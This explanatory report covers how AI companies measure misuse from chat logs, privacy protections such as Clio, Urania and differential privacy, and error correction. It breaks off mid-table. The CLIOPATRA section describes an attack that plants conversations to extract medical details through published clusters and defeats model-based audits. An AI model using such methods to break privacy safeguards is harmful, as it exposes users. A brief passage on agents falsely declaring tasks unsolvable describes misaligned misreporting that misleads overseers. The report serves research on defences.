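Assume that users send 75 billion messages a month, roughly the rate in mid-2025. Then $s$ is about 0.0000013, $\varepsilon'$ is about 15.4 and $\delta'$ is 1 in 100,000. The required noise is the smallest $\sigma$ that satisfies

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}-\frac{\varepsilon'\sigma}{\Delta}\right)-e^{\varepsilon'}\,\Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}-\frac{\varepsilon'\sigma}{\Delta}\right)\le\delta',$$

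where $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. The answer is about 2.4 messages. Without the adjustment for sampling it would be about 22. The assumed total matters little, since doubling it changes $\sigma$ by less than 0.1.

Every cell receives the same amount of noise, whatever its size:

| | Cell of 10,000 messages | Cell of 10 messages |
|---|---|---|
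| 95% range of the noise | ±5 | ±5 |
| Noise as a share of the cell | 0.05% | About 50% |
| 95% range of the sampling error | ±186 | ±6 |

The noise is trivial in the large cell but serious in the small one, although the sampling error there is slightly larger than the noise. If a service added this much noise to a published count of the 75 fraud conversations in the invented sample, the count would usually be between 70 and 80. The threshold of 25 caused far more error than this noise would.

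Rounding can also distort shares more than the noise does. OpenAI publishes shares to three decimal places, so 10 messages out of 100,000 would appear as 0.000. The 75 fraud conversations would appear as 0.001, as would any share from 0.05% to 0.15%. The noise is more visible when the comparison group is small. Ten messages out of 200 are 5%, and the noise alone could move that share to between about 2.6% and 7.4%.

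OpenAI's privacy guarantee applies to each message separately, not to everything a person sends. For someone who sends 100 messages a month, the formal guarantee for all of them together is too weak to be useful. Sampling still protects most people in practice, because a monthly sample has only about a 1 in 7,500 chance of containing any of those 100 messages. The difference between protecting single messages and protecting everything a person sends would matter much more on a small service that analysed every message.

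### Urania's private clusters

Protecting written descriptions of clusters is much harder than adding noise to a table of counts, because a single unusual conversation can affect where the clusters form and what a model writes about them. Urania, the Google system that Liu and colleagues built, gives a formal privacy guarantee for the whole process.

Urania summarises and embeds each conversation much as Clio does. A private version of k-means then adds noise while it places the cluster centres. Urania also adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. It samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the keywords with the highest noisy counts. A model then writes the cluster's description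 from those keywords, without reading any conversation or summary.

The keyword step works poorly on small clusters. In the strictest setting Liu and colleagues tested, the noise in each keyword count has a standard deviation of about seven. With 200 keywords, the largest amount added to any count would usually be more than 20. In the hypothetical cluster of 30 fraud conversations, a keyword that applied to all of them could still rank first. In a cluster of 10, no true count can exceed 10, so irrelevant keywords would usually outrank the real ones.

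Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a non-private baseline, their simplified version of Clio, on LMSYS-Chat-1M and measured how many of the baseline's topics Urania also found. Each total in this table is the sum of the $\varepsilon$ values for the clustering, cluster sizes, keyword counts and keyword list.

| Privacy setting | Total $\varepsilon$ | Topics found |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 91% |
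| Very low | 17 | 72% |
| Low | 14 | 46% |
| Medium | 8 | 27% |
| High | 5 | 8% |

Even without noise, Urania missed 9% of the topics. Most of the further loss probably came from the private clustering, which placed many centres far from any conversations. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 in the weakest privacy setting to 300 in the strictest. Between the two weakest settings, the number fell by 11% but topic coverage fell by 36%, so some kinds of conversation may have disappeared first, though Liu and colleagues could not tell which.

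The noise can also create false topics. If it lets an empty cluster pass the size check, Urania gives the cluster random keywords to hide that it is empty, and the model then describes conversations that never took place.

When a model compared the two systems' descriptions, it chose Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. The examples suggest that these choices are a poor guide to the descriptions' value. For instance, when a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the baseline filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues suspect that human readers would notice such losses more readily than the model. In a separate scoring test, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

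### Two successors that start from questions

Deciding in advance which questions the published data should help answer can reduce the information lost. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with the analysts' questions. A model identifies which attributes the answers require, such as a conversation's topic and the type of help requested. The system then builds a tree of categories for each attribute. Some categories come from the data, if enough conversations support them to pass a noisy threshold. A model without access to the conversations suggests others that are likely to be missing.

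SHIP sorts the real conversations into these categories and publishes a table of artificial records. The table approximates how often the categories occur, alone and in combination, with enough noise added to satisfy differential privacy. Analysts can then query it as often as they like without further loss of privacy.

Chen and colleagues tested how often an AI agent could answer factual questions about WildChat correctly using only each system's output:

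| $\varepsilon$ | Urania | Strongest other method | SHIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0% | 45.3% | 63.0% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 46.3% | 53.3% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 45.3% | 58.7% |

SHIP did best at every level, but it was designed for this task, while Urania was designed for open exploration. The reference answers also used a three-level hierarchy like SHIP's, which the researchers say may have favoured SHIP. SHIP's accuracy did not improve steadily as the privacy limit loosened, so noise is probably not the main cause of its remaining errors.

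SHIP can still miss rare categories. If too few conversations support a category, SHIP can include it only if the model generates it anyway, which is least likely for a new kind of fraud. SHIP also captured the order of topics in a conversation poorly. In a test on artificial chats, it made conversations appear to cover fewer topics than they did, because each long sequence of topics was too rare to meet the threshold. It could miss a gradual move from harmless questions to a scam for the same reason.

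In *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, Razeghi (2026) goes further and fixes the whole list of concepts before looking at the protected data. Each record contributes a total weight of at most one, split among a few concepts. The system totals the weights for each concept, adds noise, and publishes a "semantic plan" that lists the leading concepts with their noisy totals. A language model writes a report from the plan alone, and a program checks that the report's figures, comparisons and rankings match the plan.

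A fixed list like this one makes months easy to compare but misses kinds of fraud that are not on it. The check also cannot show whether the plan itself is right. Razeghi tested the method on consumer complaints and on reviews of restaurants and beauty products, not on conversations with an AI assistant.

Semantic plans can protect everything a person contributes, whereas Urania's guarantee covers one conversation. Semantic plans do this by capping each person's total weight, which protects heavy users but also changes what the result measures. In the invented example, suppose every account has at least five conversations, the fraud accounts do nothing but fraud, and the cap is five. Each fraud account's 20 conversations then count as five, as do the ordinary account's ten. The measured share of fraud falls from 0.1% to about 0.05%, which is the fraud accounts' share of all accounts.

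### How well do informal protections hold?

Clio has no formal privacy guarantee, so the evidence that it protects privacy comes from tests. Tamkin and colleagues scored 5,000 conversations for privacy at each stage. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private details, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries. They found none in the final clusters.

Finding no leaks is encouraging, but it gives only a rough estimate of the leak rate because there are far fewer clusters than conversations. If the 5,000 conversations formed 100 clusters, the result would rule out only leak rates above about 3%. The test also used ordinary conversations, so it could not show what would happen if someone tried to make the system leak.

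*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested whether published summaries repeat users' exact words. Mehta planted traceable strings, such as invented email addresses, in 60% of 3,000 artificial conversations. When the system described clusters by quoting example conversations, 50 of the 52 clusters containing planted strings leaked at least one. With a minimum cluster size of 25 conversations and a filter that removed email addresses, phone numbers and similar patterns, no cluster leaked a planted string.

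These safeguards cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32, hiding 41% of the topics. The 22 hidden clusters held only about 7% of the planted strings, so they probably held a similarly small share of the conversations. The perfect result is partly due to the test's design, because the filter looked for the kinds of strings that Mehta had planted. The filter would not catch a person described by job, town and recent events.

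**Unusual names.** Clio's summariser can leave out a name only if it recognises the word as a name. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on about 12,000 real names that are one letter away from something else, such as a place, a company or a mineral. For example, Albanir, a rare Brazilian name, looks like Albania. The names appeared in short passages that could describe either a person or a thing. Across the 12 models, the share of names recognised was 20% to 40% lower than for popular American names.

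In Clio, these names could be four times as likely to leak when the user's text also contained innocent instructions, such as a request to keep a word unchanged. The passages were deliberately ambiguous, so the results do not give the leak rate for ordinary chats, but they do suggest that people with uncommon names are less well protected. Models also sometimes mistook other words for names, and newer models did not generally do this less often. A summariser that makes this mistake would remove useful details without protecting anyone.

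Deliberate attempts to extract a secret are a harder test of the protections. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) studied an attacker who adds their own conversations to the data and then reads the published clusters. They tested the attack on a local copy of Clio running on WildChat, not on Anthropic's live system, and used invented medical conversations as the targets. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the disease.

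With Claude models and about 1,000 conversations, the attack identified the disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for a model that guessed from the known details alone. A more cautious version of the attack answered in only 17% of cases, but all of its answers were correct. Another family of models leaked much more. The attack answered in 65% of cases, and 98% of those answers were correct.

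The summaries were a weak first barrier, as Claude 3 Haiku still mentioned the disease for 49% of the target conversations and the gender for 53%. These figures are much higher than the 1.5% in Clio's own test, partly because every target conversation was medical and Annamalai and colleagues counted details that do not identify anyone on their own.

Clio's audit did no better at detecting leaks. The attack had extracted a disease from 163 clusters across four model families, but the auditing models flagged none of them and gave more than half the top score for privacy. The explanations they generated were that the descriptions contained no names or locations and that the symptoms were common. However, age, gender and symptoms can together identify a person even though each may be harmless alone.

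Larger datasets gave better protection. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the cautious version of the attack succeeded against Claude models in 26% of cases with a dataset of 1,000 conversations, 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. Sampling, which the main experiments left out, makes the attack harder still. In the invented example, a target's conversation has only a 1 in 80 chance of entering the sample, and so does each conversation the attacker plants.

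Anthropic considers an attack using planted conversations possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. It publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, and the planted conversations would also have to get past human reviewers. For the 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave the clusters to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits. They could not identify any users, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic does not count this as a violation because the link revealed nothing about an identifiable person or organisation.

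Annamalai and colleagues reply that the Imperial test did not adequately rule out their attack. They argue that wider access gives outside researchers, or people who know them, the knowledge and motive to plant conversations. The Imperial result is good evidence that an outsider cannot easily identify people from the clusters Anthropic released, but only weak evidence about an attacker who influences the data beforehand. The CLIOPATRA experiments show that Clio's layers can all fail together, but not that anyone could make this happen at a reasonable cost on Claude's full traffic.

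Planted conversations could also distort a study without exposing anyone. A group with many accounts might make a topic look more common than it is, or create a cluster about a problem that does not exist. Anthropic considers this a threat to research integrity rather than to privacy, and judges it similarly impractical.

### The case for testing and the case for proof

Tamkin and colleagues relied on several tested layers of protection because formal guarantees are difficult to apply to free text. Urania's results support this choice. Even at an $\varepsilon$ of about 5, a looser privacy limit than the one in Signals, Urania lost 92% of the baseline's topics. A study with so little detail would be of little use for discovering unexpected behaviour. Anthropic adds that if all data were withheld, society would have to respond to AI without knowing how people use it.

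The main argument for a formal guarantee is that tests cover only the attacks somebody has thought of. For example, a simple test by Liu and colleagues barely detected a leak in their version of Clio, scoring 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing, but the later CLIOPATRA attack extracted diseases with near certainty. A formal guarantee holds no matter what the attacker already knows, and it does not depend on a model recognising a name. Separate layers of protection add less safety than they seem to if the same conversation can defeat all of them, a risk that Tamkin and colleagues also acknowledge.

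However, the guarantee weakens as $\varepsilon$ increases. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked Urania with Claude models and an $\varepsilon$ of 25, the share of correct answers fell from 100% to 48%. At 50, it was 65%, and with one other model family it was still 100%. Values this high guarantee very little in the worst case. Differential privacy also covers only what the company publishes, so it does not protect the original logs from hackers or from staff who can open them.

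In measurement, noise is easier to account for than deletion. The noise in Signals averages zero before rounding and has a known size, so an analyst can include it in the margin of error. Outsiders usually cannot do this for clusters that a threshold or an audit removed, because they do not know what those clusters contained. Private clustering also lacks this advantage, because an analyst cannot tell from its $\varepsilon$ which topics it lost.

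The better choice therefore depends on what a company wants to publish. For counts in fixed categories, a formal guarantee reduces accuracy very little, so there is little reason to omit it. For descriptions of newly discovered behaviour, a strict guarantee still removes most of the detail, so thresholds, human review and outside testing are more practical, although they have not been proven to protect privacy. No form of protection can show the public what one offender is doing while hiding what every other individual does. A strict guarantee for each user makes the results almost the same whether or not any one person took part, even if that person sent thousands of scam messages.

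## How do these errors change conclusions about misuse?

In the invented example, fraud makes up 0.1% of conversations. The company could report 0.11%, 0.075% or 0.03%, depending on which stage of the process the figure comes from. The counts in this table are averages per 100,000 conversations.

| Stage | Cases counted | Rate | Distance from the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 0.1% | None |
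| Conversations left after exclusions | 75 | 0.075% | −0.025 points |
| Fraud still recognisable from the summaries | 67.5 | 0.0675% | −0.0325 points |
| Fraud correctly labelled | 60 | 0.06% | −0.04 points |
| Everything labelled as fraud | 110 | 0.11% | +0.01 points |
| Fraud visible in published clusters | 30 | 0.03% | −0.07 points |

The flagged rate of 0.11% is the closest to the truth only because errors in opposite directions nearly cancel. Exclusions, summaries and missed labels lower the count by 40, and false alarms raise it by 50.

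Correcting only some of the errors therefore makes the figure less accurate. The uncorrected figure of 0.11% is 10% above the true rate for all conversations. The Rogan–Gladen correction lowers it to 0.075%, which is 25% too low. If staff instead read the 110 flagged conversations and dropped the false alarms, they would report 0.06%, which is 40% too low.

The correction is still worth making, because the errors cancel only near one particular rate. If $t$ is the true rate, and the exclusions and error rates stay the same, then

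$$\text{flagged rate}\approx0.05\%+0.6\,t,\qquad \text{corrected rate}\approx0.75\,t.$$

The 0.05% is false alarms, which hardly depend on the amount of fraud. If fraud doubled, the flagged rate would rise by only 55%, from 0.11% to 0.17%. If fraud stopped, the company would still report 0.05%. The corrected rate is always a quarter too low, but it doubles when fraud doubles and falls to zero when fraud stops. It is therefore the better measure of whether fraud is rising, even though the uncorrected rate happens to be closer to the true level.

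Published clusters can exaggerate a change. Suppose fraud appears in one group of 30 and three groups of 10, and the three smaller groups are hidden because they fall below the threshold of 25. If fraud tripled and every group grew in proportion, all four groups would be visible, and the visible count would rise sixfold, from 30 to 180.

### Comparing languages and months

Suppose the company analyses 100,000 conversations in each of two languages with equal amounts of fraud. The model correctly flags 60 cases in each. Its specificity is 99.95% in the first language but 99.9% in the second, perhaps because more speakers of the second ask for help with genuine letters from banks. It therefore raises about 50 false alarms in the first language and 100 in the second, so the measured fraud rates are 0.11% and 0.16% even though the true rates are equal. A significance test would not catch this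 error, because chance alone would produce so large a gap only about once in 400 comparisons. The gap would count as statistically significant, although it comes entirely from false alarms.

In a safety run, staff could discover this by reading the 270 flagged conversations, since they would find 60 real cases in each language. Reading them would not reveal whether the model missed more cases in one language. If the second language had twice as much fraud but the model caught only 40% of it instead of 80%, staff would again find 60 real cases in each. Clio's accuracy figures for 15 languages cannot show this either, because they come from harmless conversations.

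Comparisons over time go wrong when the company changes something between months. In each row of this table, the actual number of fraud conversations stays at 10,000 a month.

| Invented change | Flagged rate | Rate after correcting the labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11% | 0.075% |
| Bans exclude another 2,000 fraud conversations | 0.09% | 0.05% |
| A new model raises 20 false alarms instead of 50 | 0.08% | 0.075% |

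The second row assumes that banned people open new accounts and carry on. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operator who regained access to Claude within days of a ban. The company would see its corrected rate fall by a third and might credit its bans, even though the bans had only moved conversations out of the data.

In the third row, a more accurate labelling model makes behaviour appear to have improved. Correcting for label errors fixes this only if the analyst measures the new model's error rates. An analyst who used the old model's rates would get 0.038% and wrongly conclude that fraud had halved.

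A company can also change what counts as misuse. During the 2024 US election, Anthropic banned all political campaigning with Claude, and most of the election activity it removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material. From 15 September 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) narrowed the ban to uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. By April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) listed creating campaign content among the legitimate requests that Claude should help with. If, hypothetically, 70 of 100 violations in 2024 had been ordinary campaigning, the same requests would count as only 30 violations in 2026. Comparing the two years would require applying the same definition to both.

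Counts of reports to the authorities have the same weakness. In 2025 the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) received more than 1.5 million reports linking generative AI to child sexual exploitation. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), 1.1 million of these came from Amazon AI Services and contained no actionable information, so one company's reporting practice accounts for nearly three-quarters of the total. Online platforms' reports of child sex trafficking rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes that rise to a law that widened reporting duties, and considers the new figure more realistic.

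### Clio's safety cases

Anthropic's best evidence that log analysis helps against misuse is the specific operations that Clio uncovered. Tamkin and colleagues say the search-keyword network was discovered in late September 2024. On Clio's map, popular topics sit close together, and rarer ones can appear as separate islands. According to Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*, the spammers formed one of these islands because their accounts did almost nothing except ask for keywords. They had apparently worded their prompts to avoid Anthropic's usual filters.

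The other two operations also stood out through repetition. The explicit role play used a shared prompt, and the resold access produced a suspiciously large amount of traffic. Tamkin and colleagues add that a search for matching text would have missed several of the operations because of their formats, but Clio grouped them by meaning.

These cases are good evidence that clustering can reveal coordination not visible in single conversations. Staff investigated the accounts before removing them, so the conclusion does not rest on a model's summary or on the boundary of a cluster. But the cases don't show how often the method succeeds, because Tamkin and colleagues don't say how many suspicious clusters turned out to be innocent, or how many networks other methods found and Clio missed.

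The cases are even weaker evidence of how common misuse is. Tamkin and colleagues call two of the clusters large but give neither the number of conversations in them nor a total from which to calculate a share. The method is also more likely to detect repetitive misuse, because accounts that share a template end up in one cluster, while a group that writes every prompt afresh may be scattered over dozens. Three repetitive operations therefore do not show that most organised misuse is repetitive.

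Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports that election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of use across Claude.ai and the API, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the US vote. In about two-thirds of the election-related conversations, users asked Claude to explain or analyse politics.

Those figures measure only how common the topic is, and even that level is uncertain. Suppose election conversations were 0.5% of the total and the screening model found all of them, but also wrongly selected 0.5% of everything else. The measured share would be about 1%, twice the true share. The rise before the vote is more believable than the level, because a constant rate of false alarms could not have caused it.

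On misuse, Anthropic reports only that a small proportion of election conversations broke its rules, and that it took about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide over the year. These included warnings and, in some cases, bans for repeat violators. The number of actions is not enough to calculate how common misuse was, because someone Anthropic warned and then banned might count twice, and a single action could follow one conversation or many.

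The computer-use launch provides the least quantitative evidence, since Anthropic published no misuse rate for it. Anthropic ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude had operated a computer, and staff used the results to refine safeguards and act against some accounts. This was a sensible use of Clio because nobody knew in advance what people would try.

### When an analysis finds no misuse

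A company may also want to say that a kind of misuse is not happening. After the same launch, Sumers and colleagues wrote that the most harmful behaviour they saw was limited advertising spam on online marketplaces. They left out known red-teamers, people who test a system by trying to misuse it. Their monitoring had flagged attempts to buy components for explosives, which presumably came from those testers.

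How much reassurance this gives depends on what the monitoring would have missed. The upper limit of about $3/n$ for a sample of $n$ conversations with no cases applies only if the process recognises every case. If it recognises a share $Se$, the limit becomes

$$p_{\max}\approx\frac{3}{n\,Se}.$$

With 100,000 conversations and a sensitivity of 80%, the limit is about 0.004%. If offenders disguise their requests and the process recognises only 10% of them, the limit rises to 0.03%, which would allow 2,400 cases among the invented company's 8,000,000 covered conversations. Calculating the limit requires knowing $Se$ for behaviour that nobody has found. Analysts can test a system on misuse they have imagined, but monitoring for unforeseen harms is supposed to catch misuse they have not imagined.

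Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio cannot prove there is no misuse, because errors in its pipeline or deliberate evasion could cause it to miss harm. They recommend using other methods alongside it.

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* contains a more recent claim of this kind. In cases from December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable and Mythos, its most capable models. The only misuse case of any type involving these models was illicit distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. Anthropic credits the models' strong safeguards, and one of its biological cases supports this. A researcher working on bird flu spent weeks using weak, older models because classifiers blocked such work on the better ones.

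In that case, the work also moved elsewhere instead of stopping. In another, a platform used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse, and it reached Claude through a service that retained no data, which hid the content from Anthropic. Most of the nine months had also passed before many people could try to misuse Anthropic's most capable model. On 3 June 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) still described that model as not yet available to the wider public. The safeguards probably do reduce misuse of these models, but we can't tell by how much from the absence of cases.

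OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company found no evidence that its models had given hackers new offensive capabilities. OpenAI based this finding on a comparison of what the models provided with what was already publicly available, which is a reasonable test of the text in the logs. But one group mostly asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere, and OpenAI could not verify what happened outside ChatGPT.

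Prevalence is the wrong measure for rare and severe misuse. If one conversation in ten million helped someone carry out an attack that killed thousands, a rate of 0.00001% would be accurate but would not reflect the danger. Clio would also probably miss that conversation.

Anthropic found one of its most worrying biological cases by means other than privacy-preserving analysis. In May 2026, a classifier built to catch such cases blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed altering the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more harmful. Investigators traced the request to a platform that had hidden its traffic and served dozens of life-science researchers. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This count is a minimum for activity that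 Anthropic could see and attribute, not an estimate of dangerous research.

Tamkin and colleagues answer worries about Clio's errors by treating its output as a starting point for investigation. They say it needs further validation before anyone bases a decision on it, and Anthropic takes no automatic action based solely on clusters. In the invented example, applying the fraud label to all 8,000,000 covered conversations would flag 4,800 real cases of fraud and about 4,000 harmless conversations. If those false alarms came from different accounts, automatic bans would punish thousands of innocent people, whereas a careful reader could clear most of the false alarms.

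Relying on confirmed leads works well for protecting users but poorly for measuring misuse. A count of them is only a minimum, because it leaves out the 1,200 cases that the process missed in covered conversations and the 4,000 cases in excluded conversations.

### What company misuse reports leave out

Anthropic and OpenAI regularly publish reports on accounts they have caught misusing their models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page about the team behind its reports, lists detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources as starting points for investigations. OpenAI's cases can also start outside its logs. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) credits a lead from WhatsApp for the company's investigation of a scam network in Cambodia. The published cases therefore depend on where investigators looked and who tipped them off. They are useful for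 learning how offenders work, but they are not a representative sample of misuse.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (April 2025) says that investigators used Clio, staged summaries and classifiers. It describes four cases: a commercial service running over 100 political bot accounts, an attempt to break into security cameras, a recruitment scam, and a novice who built malware. Anthropic says it chose these cases because they clearly illustrate emerging trends, and that it had not confirmed any real-world success in the last three.

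The report calls its cases "representative of broader patterns", but readers can't test this claim because the report gives no total number of cases and no error rates. Undetected cases make the amount of misuse look too small, and choosing striking examples makes the typical case look too sophisticated. One of the report's main lessons, that users are starting to have models direct whole networks of bots, is based on only one of the four operations it describes.

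**Anthropic, June 2026.** Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic summarized each account's activity, extracted the attack techniques from the summary, and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first half of that period to 56.1% in the second.

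Chance cannot explain a rise of 22.6 points if the two halves contained similar numbers of accounts, but two errors that Guru and colleagues disclose might explain it. They included only accounts with enough detail to identify the techniques, and they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The ratio of higher-risk to low-risk accounts rose from about 0.50 to 1.28, so the whole rise would appear without any change in behaviour if higher-risk accounts became about 2.5 times as likely to enter the dataset, relative to low-risk ones.

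An improvement that large in one year is possible but would be surprising, so some of the increase is probably real. Guru and colleagues support this reading by pointing to a shift towards techniques that attackers use after entering a network, such as listing its accounts. This is useful evidence, but better detection of serious attackers would produce the same shift. Anthropic has since used the findings to update its classifiers to catch the highest-risk accounts, so the next edition may show a further rise for that reason alone.

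Guru and colleagues publish no error rate for the summaries or the extracted techniques. They report 16 techniques for the typical account. Omissions would make that figure too low, while selecting well-documented accounts raises it. A selected subset of banned accounts also cannot establish their conclusion that the number of attackers using AI is growing.

These analyses treat each account as one "actor", which could undercount or overcount the people or groups involved. In the September 2026 report, one account was a relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, while the Chinese company Alibaba ran a distillation campaign from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. If cyber attackers also share accounts or use many at once, a change in how they do so could look like a change in the number of attackers.

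Anthropic's September 2026 report is more open about how cases were selected than the one from 2025. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. That warning also applies to the report's claims about trends, such as the claim that AI's role in cyber operations has become increasingly autonomous. If a company always selects the most novel cases, the cases it publishes will become more advanced even if ordinary misuse stays the same.

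One case in the report shows how far a count of harmful messages could understate misuse. A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played over 4,700 invented people, while the apps told users that everyone was human. In two weeks in April 2026, the studio sent about 2.36 million messages, and at least 25,000 people took part in the conversations. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic says the deception was not visible in any single exchange. A model that labelled each exchange perfectly from its text could therefore have classed nearly all of them as harmless role play. A count of operations would record this as one case, although it may be among the largest in the report by number of people deceived.

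In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than others use it to carry them out. It also said that a meaningful share of the activity it investigates falls into a "gray zone" of requests, such as translations, that could be innocent or abusive.

The executive summary with the estimate gives neither its unit nor its error rates, and both could change the ratio considerably. People checking a suspicious message usually say so, while scammers have a reason to hide their purpose. If the method recognised 90% of the checks but only 45% of the scams, a measured ratio of 3 to 1 would mean a true ratio of 1.5 to 1. But if half of the apparent scams were genuine business letters, the true ratio would be 6 to 1. Even an exact ratio would not compare benefit with harm, because one scammer can send a single ChatGPT text to thousands of people.

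Adding up the companies' reports would not produce a total either. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that offenders may use different AI models at different points in their work, so each company sees only part of an operation. The same offender can also appear twice. OpenAI linked the political bot service in Anthropic's 2025 report to "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before. It could do so because Anthropic had published details of the case, which a bare count would not have included.

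## How can the errors be measured and checked from outside?

Outsiders can tell little about the errors from a published percentage, because the model's count doesn't separate real fraud from false alarms. Several checks can show how large the errors are, but most require the original conversations, which only the company has.

### Reading a sample, including what the model did not flag

The most direct check is for people to read some conversations and compare their judgement with the model's. If they read only flagged conversations, they will find false alarms but no missed cases. Finding missed cases of a rare behaviour takes a lot of reading. In the invented sample of 100,000 conversations, the model misses 15 of the 75 about fraud. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 15, people would need to read about 18,000 unflagged conversations.

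The 2026 guide to log analysis by Dubois and colleagues suggests that analysts read more conversations where mistakes are likely, such as those in rare categories and those that were hard for the model to classify. Suppose the model gives each conversation a fraud score, and ten of the 15 missed cases are among the 2,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores. Reading those 2,000 would uncover all ten. The other five, probably the best disguised, would remain among nearly 98,000 conversations with lower scores. The analyst must also weight the results to account for each conversation's chance of selection, or fraud will look far more common than it is.

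The guide also recommends hiding the model's label and the researchers' expected result from readers, because someone who sees "fraud" above an ambiguous letter may look for reasons to agree. It advises using several readers for subjective questions, such as harmfulness, and specialists for technical subjects.

Even a high accuracy score depends on the definition used to measure it. In the guide's worked example, Dubois and colleagues wanted to detect AI agents that refused cybersecurity tasks. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed refusals worded differently, so they used a model instead. Its labels were 99% accurate in a test on 400 transcripts. But while reviewing the results, they noticed that some agents had given up and declared the task unsolvable, and they widened their definition of refusal to include this.

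Reading cannot correct for conversations that the company excluded, or reveal a purpose that the text does not show.

### Planting conversations of a known type

Mehta planted traceable strings in artificial conversations to see whether private details leaked out. An analyst can use the same method to see whether the process misses misuse. The analyst writes conversations about fraud, adds them to a copy of the real sample and runs the whole process on it. Because the analyst knows where each planted conversation is, they can check whether its summary mentions the fraud, whether the model labels it correctly, which cluster it joins and whether that cluster meets the aggregation threshold.

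The planted conversations should be about as rare as the real ones, because the number of similar conversations affects how they are clustered, though not how each one is labeled. A thousand planted frauds would probably form their own clusters, while 75 might be grouped with business letters. The number of accounts also matters, because 100 planted conversations assigned to 100 accounts may pass a threshold that would hide the same conversations if they came from five.

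If the analyst plants 100 fraud conversations and the model flags 80, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 71% to 87%. Ten runs with 100 new conversations each would narrow the interval to a few points without making fraud unrealistically common in any one run. The analyst can also plant harmless lookalikes, such as genuine bank letters and chapters of crime novels, to see which cause false alarms.

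If an analyst adds the test conversations after the company has applied its exclusions, the test doesn't check those exclusions. Staff could instead hold the conversations through ordinary test accounts, on the website and through the API, and count how many reach the dataset.

Dubois and colleagues recommend synthetic data when real examples of a category are rare or missing. Its main weakness is a lack of realism. A model asked to write a scammer's conversation may state the purpose more plainly than a scammer would, and a related model may easily recognise the result. Copies of confirmed frauds would be more realistic, but those frauds were caught, so they are probably easier to detect than the ones that were missed. Neither kind of example can test for misuse that nobody has thought of.

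### Running the analysis again

Researchers can repeat an analysis with another model, prompt or number of clusters without anyone reading the conversations. Even with the same settings, the clusters can differ between runs because the algorithm may start from different cluster centres. A fraud cluster that appears in nine runs out of ten is unlikely to be a result of the starting centres alone. If it appears in only two, its absence from a published study is very weak evidence that there was no fraud.

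Dubois and colleagues list how much results vary between runs, and why, as an open question. Stable results can still be wrong, so disagreements between methods are often more useful. If two models disagree about a conversation, or a model disagrees with a keyword search, that conversation is a good candidate for human reading.

Repeated runs are especially valuable when a company changes its model. The guide says that analysts must then validate the entire setup again, because models respond differently to the same instructions. A company that publishes a trend should also label one month of conversations with both the old and the new model. In the invented case where a new model lowered the measured fraud rate from 0.11% to 0.08%, this test would have shown the same drop, and a change in behaviour could not have caused it because both models would have labelled the same conversations.

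### Estimating what two detectors both missed

Capture–recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, can also estimate how many cases two detectors have missed. Biologists catch some fish, mark them, release them and then catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates what share of all the fish they caught the first time.

Suppose one detector finds 60 fraud conversations in the invented sample, another finds 50, and 40 appear on both lists. The first detector caught 40 of the second detector's 50 cases, or 80%. If it caught the same share of all fraud, the total is 60 divided by 0.8. In general, if the detectors find $n_1$ and $n_2$ cases and $m$ appear on both lists, the estimate is

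$$\hat N=\frac{n_1n_2}{m}=\frac{60\times50}{40}=75.$$

The two lists contain 70 different conversations, so about five escaped both detectors. The standard error is about three cases.

The estimate is correct here because the detectors' mistakes are unrelated. Detectors that tend to miss the same cases agree too often, which inflates the estimate of the first one's sensitivity. Every row of this table has 75 real cases, and the detectors still find 60 and 50 of them.

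| Cases on both lists | Cases on at least one list | Estimated total | Cases really missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
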